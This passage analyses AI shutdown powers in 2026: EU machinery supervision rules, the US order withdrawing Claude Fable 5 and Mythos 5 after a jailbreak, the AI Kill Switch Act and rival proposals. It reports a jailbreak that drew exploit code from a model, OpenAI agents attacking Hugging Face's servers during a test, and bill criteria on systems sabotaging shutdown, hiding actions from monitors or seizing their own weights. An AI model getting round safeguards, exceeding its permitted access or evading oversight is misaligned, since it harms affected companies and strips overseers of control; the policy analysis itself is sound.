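The 2026 regulation also removed machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Article 14, so AI-controlled machines will still need human oversight. The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26, so a factory's duty to suspend a dangerous machine will depend on other rules, such as workplace safety law.

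The Machinery Regulation has a separate rule for autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless tractors. Where relevant, these machines must have a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor. The supervisor must be able to follow the machine's operation and movement, and must get a warning of any danger that calls for intervention. The function allows the supervisor only to start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor must be able to see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or through a camera, and the machine's protective devices must be working.

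The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. Switching off the supervision therefore stops the machine, whereas the bypass on Tangmere let the train keep running.

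## Shutdown by government order: Claude Fable 5 and the AI Kill Switch Act

The EU AI Act leaves the decision to stop an AI system mostly to the companies that supply and use it. In June 2026 the US government itself decided to stop two of the world's most capable AI models. It had no law written for the purpose, so it used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Six weeks later, two members of Congress proposed a law specifying who may order such a shutdown and when.

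### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence.

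Anthropic received a government order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

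The order formally applied only to foreigners, but it became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic had no way to cut off only their access. Feldgoise and colleagues advise choosing the least disruptive stop. An official would have had to know what the company could switch off separately to do that.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

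Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reasons for it. The government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, although the company had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed had prompted the order. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow ones would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every company. In later tests, it found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same exploit code. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

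These tests are a good answer to the Amazon report, but they don't cover any evidence the government has kept to itself. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in getting its models back on sale. The government has not published the directive or stated its exact legal basis, as Perez notes, so outsiders can't tell whether officials knew something more or overreacted.

Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's broader conclusion that the government has enormous power to treat advanced AI as a national security asset, but no coherent framework for when to use that power or by what standard. An executive order of 2 June had recognised the risks of advanced models but did not specify who could halt one. Later that month OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, which rested on voluntary agreements rather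 than an order. Perez describes the company as complying under protest.

### How access came back

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared it for "certain trusted partners" but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but a short list of known organisations is much easier to vet than the general public. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

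In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, which continued to affect users after the shutdown ended.

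Anthropic also committed to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic does not say which of these commitments the government demanded. The FAA's conditions for the 737 MAX, by contrast, were public, and foreign regulators could check them. Still, Perez sees the staged return as an advance on existing rules for stopping AI, which barely address restarting it.

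Anthropic and several other companies, including Amazon, also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things. A scale like this would have helped the officials who had to decide on 12 June whether one report justified a shutdown.

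### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives. The bill would cover a company that meets three conditions:

- It runs an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at market prices.
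- It offers that system to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- It earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, counting its affiliates' earnings.

The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions within 90 days and then every year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) also lists the ability to throttle (slow down) a system. The bill's text, however, only requires the department to consider mandating throttling, along with other milder measures such as disabling a single capability and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier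 version of the model.

The power to order a stop would belong to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA. The secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any one of these would count, if it happened outside structured testing:

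- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include removing safety restrictions without permission and gaining access to its own *weights*, the numbers that it learned in training and that make it work.

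The second of these is hard to meet, but the third is very easy to meet because a model that once hid a trivial action from a monitor would qualify, even if it harmed no one. The main protection against an excessive response is the requirement that the ordered action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. The department would then verify this, for example by inspecting the site, and report to Congress.

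A company that disagreed would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the shutdown would continue during the review. If the secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court, no expiry date for the order, and no conditions for lifting it.

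The fine for defying an order could reach $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company that earns more than that from its model would lose more money by obeying the order than by paying the fine. But the department could ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court could then order the company to comply.

Another clause excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This makes sense for a flaw found in a routine check, but read literally, the clause would also excuse a kill switch that failed during an emergency. The bill does not explicitly require companies to test their switches.

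### Would it have covered the incidents that prompted it?

The bill is not a good fit for either the withdrawal of Fable 5 or the attack on Hugging Face, although Lieu's office presents it as a response to both.

In June a person had tricked the model, and no harm had followed. The bill's examples all describe a system acting against its instructions or controls, which is a different problem from a user getting around a safeguard. The government could still argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend. The bill also requires that an incident has already occurred, whereas the June order was meant to prevent one.

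The July agents acted against their controls during a test, so OpenAI could claim the exclusion for structured testing. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that agents attacking another company's servers are no longer in one. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court might have to settle the argument. Limiting the exclusion to tests that stay contained would remove most of the doubt.

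### Rival bills

Two other proposals followed in September. The bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*). The Republican Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September.

None of the three had become law by early December 2026. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted to pass shutdown powers in the lame-duck session, the weeks before a new Congress takes office in January. Bills that have not passed by then expire and have to be reintroduced.

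### California, South Korea and China

Two years earlier, California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of all copies of the model under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. The same day, he signed a law requiring the state's emergency office to expand its assessment of AI's threats to critical infrastructure (Governor of California, 2024).

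The incidents of summer 2026 brought the idea back. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, which revived parts of the vetoed bill (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). China Daily's *California governor calls for 'kill switch' for AI models* (2026) reports that the order cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, as well as agents that had hacked other companies. The order gave a group of experts two months to produce recommendations.

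California's proposals came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists independent testing throughout a model's development, limits on AI that designs its own successors, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could use that power when a company refuses to contain a system itself, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, which the federal bill does not require.

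The recommendations need legislation to take effect. Lawmakers can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization already provides for an "emergency shutdown" of services that include AI. The head of a central government agency may request one to prevent urgent danger to people's lives or bodies, and the provider must comply unless it has a good reason not to. This leaves some judgment with the provider, who may know that a sudden stop would be more dangerous than the fault.

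| | Who may call for a stop | What justifies it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive of June 2026 | Commerce Department | National security, without details | Lifted on 30 June |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident that has occurred | Bill |
| California recommendations | The state | An emergency that the company has not contained | Proposal |
| South Korea's framework act | Head of a central agency | Urgent danger to life or body | Law |

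China handles shutdowns through ordinary regulation. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, authorities can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. The measures also govern political content, so this power extends well beyond accidents. A separate, nonbinding safety framework calls for people to keep ultimate control of AI systems.

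Perez surveyed 40 instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding rules on stopping AI in only seven. None of the 40 fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again. The AI Kill Switch Act would partly settle what to preserve by protecting weights and operating records. Perez would go further than the bill by requiring a working stop at every point where someone can halt an agent, including the infrastructure it runs on, and by giving supervisors and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence.

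### The case for a government switch

One argument for shutdown by government order is speed. An AI incident may involve several companies, none of which has authority over the others. In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, ControlAI, a campaign group that supports the Lieu bill, imagines a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system. Finding the right people there and persuading them to act could take days. A regulator with evidence of an emergency may also need to stop several companies at once, and ControlAI argues that no infrastructure exists for this.

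The first two premises are sound, and the Hugging Face attack illustrates both. But the conclusion also requires a third premise, that the government will know whom to order. In the Hugging Face case, nobody knew until OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July, and faster reporting would have helped only after that point. The federal bill's 15-day deadline would have let OpenAI wait until 4 August to report the incident, whereas California's experts recommend a 48-hour deadline.

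The other argument is that a company loses revenue if it stops its model, while other people bear most of the harm if it doesn't. Suppose a model earns $30 million a day, and its developer sees a 10% chance that another day of operation will cause $1 billion of damage. If the developer expects to pay for only a fifth of that damage, its expected cost is $20 million, so it makes more money by keeping the model running. The expected cost to everyone is $100 million, so a government that counts all the damage would order a stop.

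Making the developer liable for the full $100 million in damage would remove this conflict without a kill switch. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks, partly to establish that kind of liability. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a company may not be able to pay for a real catastrophe. Emergency powers are still needed for those cases, and California's version is the most precisely targeted because it applies only after a company refuses.

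Some supporters also think a switch would help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, quoted by Lieu's office, argues that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and win more customers. If so, companies have a good reason to build the switch without a law, and the law matters mainly for companies that still don't build one. His argument has little bearing on whether officials should be able to use the switch.

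### The case against

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off, and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act answers the first question but answers the other two only loosely. The secretary could choose anything from suspending one account to shutting down a whole system, and a "loss-of-control scenario" could cover almost any goal that a developer didn't intend.

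Loose wording makes abuse easier. An official could order a shutdown to punish a company for its politics, and the company would lose business immediately, even if a court later sided with it. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law, and a federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful*. The bill would require the secretary to consult two other senior officials, but all three serve the same president.

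Lieu and Moran could reply that the government already has a kill switch in export controls, as it showed in June, and that a law would at least require a finding, a report to Congress and a role for a court. That would be a strong reply if the bill replaced the existing power. But the bill does not restrict the use of export controls, so an administration that found the bill's conditions inconvenient could use export controls again.

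A shutdown also harms people who had nothing to do with the incident. Anthropic said the June shutdown affected hundreds of millions of people. McEachran warns that a kill switch could disrupt work around the world and advises organisations to plan for one. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' records could lose it on a Friday evening, when too few staff are on duty to do the work by hand. The damage depends heavily on what remains available. In June customers could switch to Anthropic's older models, the kind of fallback the bill asks the department to consider. Under the bill, though, only the company could ask the secretary or the appeals court to review an order, so the hospital would have to rely on the company to challenge it.

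The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title. A mandatory switch could cause a disaster if an attacker gained control of it and cut off services that hospitals or power companies rely on. Any remote stop carries this risk, and the authentication checks that protect an AI agent's stop command would reduce it. But a switch for a service with hundreds of millions of users is a far more attractive target than a switch for one agent.

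Officials will often have to decide with poor evidence, which can justify a short shutdown but not a long one. Suppose a shutdown costs $50 million a day and might prevent a cyberattack that would cost $10 billion. A one-day shutdown is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing the attack. An 18-day shutdown, about as long as Fable 5 was unavailable, costs $900 million and needs a chance above 9%. An order could therefore lapse after a few days unless the government produced better evidence, whereas under the bill as written, the first day's evidence could be enough to keep a model offline indefinitely.

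Finally, no order can recall a model that its developer has published for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues warn that risks spread "irreversibly once weights are released", and they estimate that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model is dangerous enough to shut down, a downloadable model may have the same abilities within a year, in which case the order will only have delayed the danger. A delay of a few months can still be valuable if companies use it to repair the software that the model could attack.

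Lieu has concentrated on closed models. In an interview published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), he cited their unauthorised hacks as the reason to pass the bill this year. The bill would also cover a large company that runs a downloadable model as a paid service, if the model and the revenue are big enough. It would not cover a criminal who runs the same model on private machines. It also would not cover a developer that publishes weights without offering a service, unless the department used its power to widen the definitions. Even then, that developer could only switch off the copies it runs itself.
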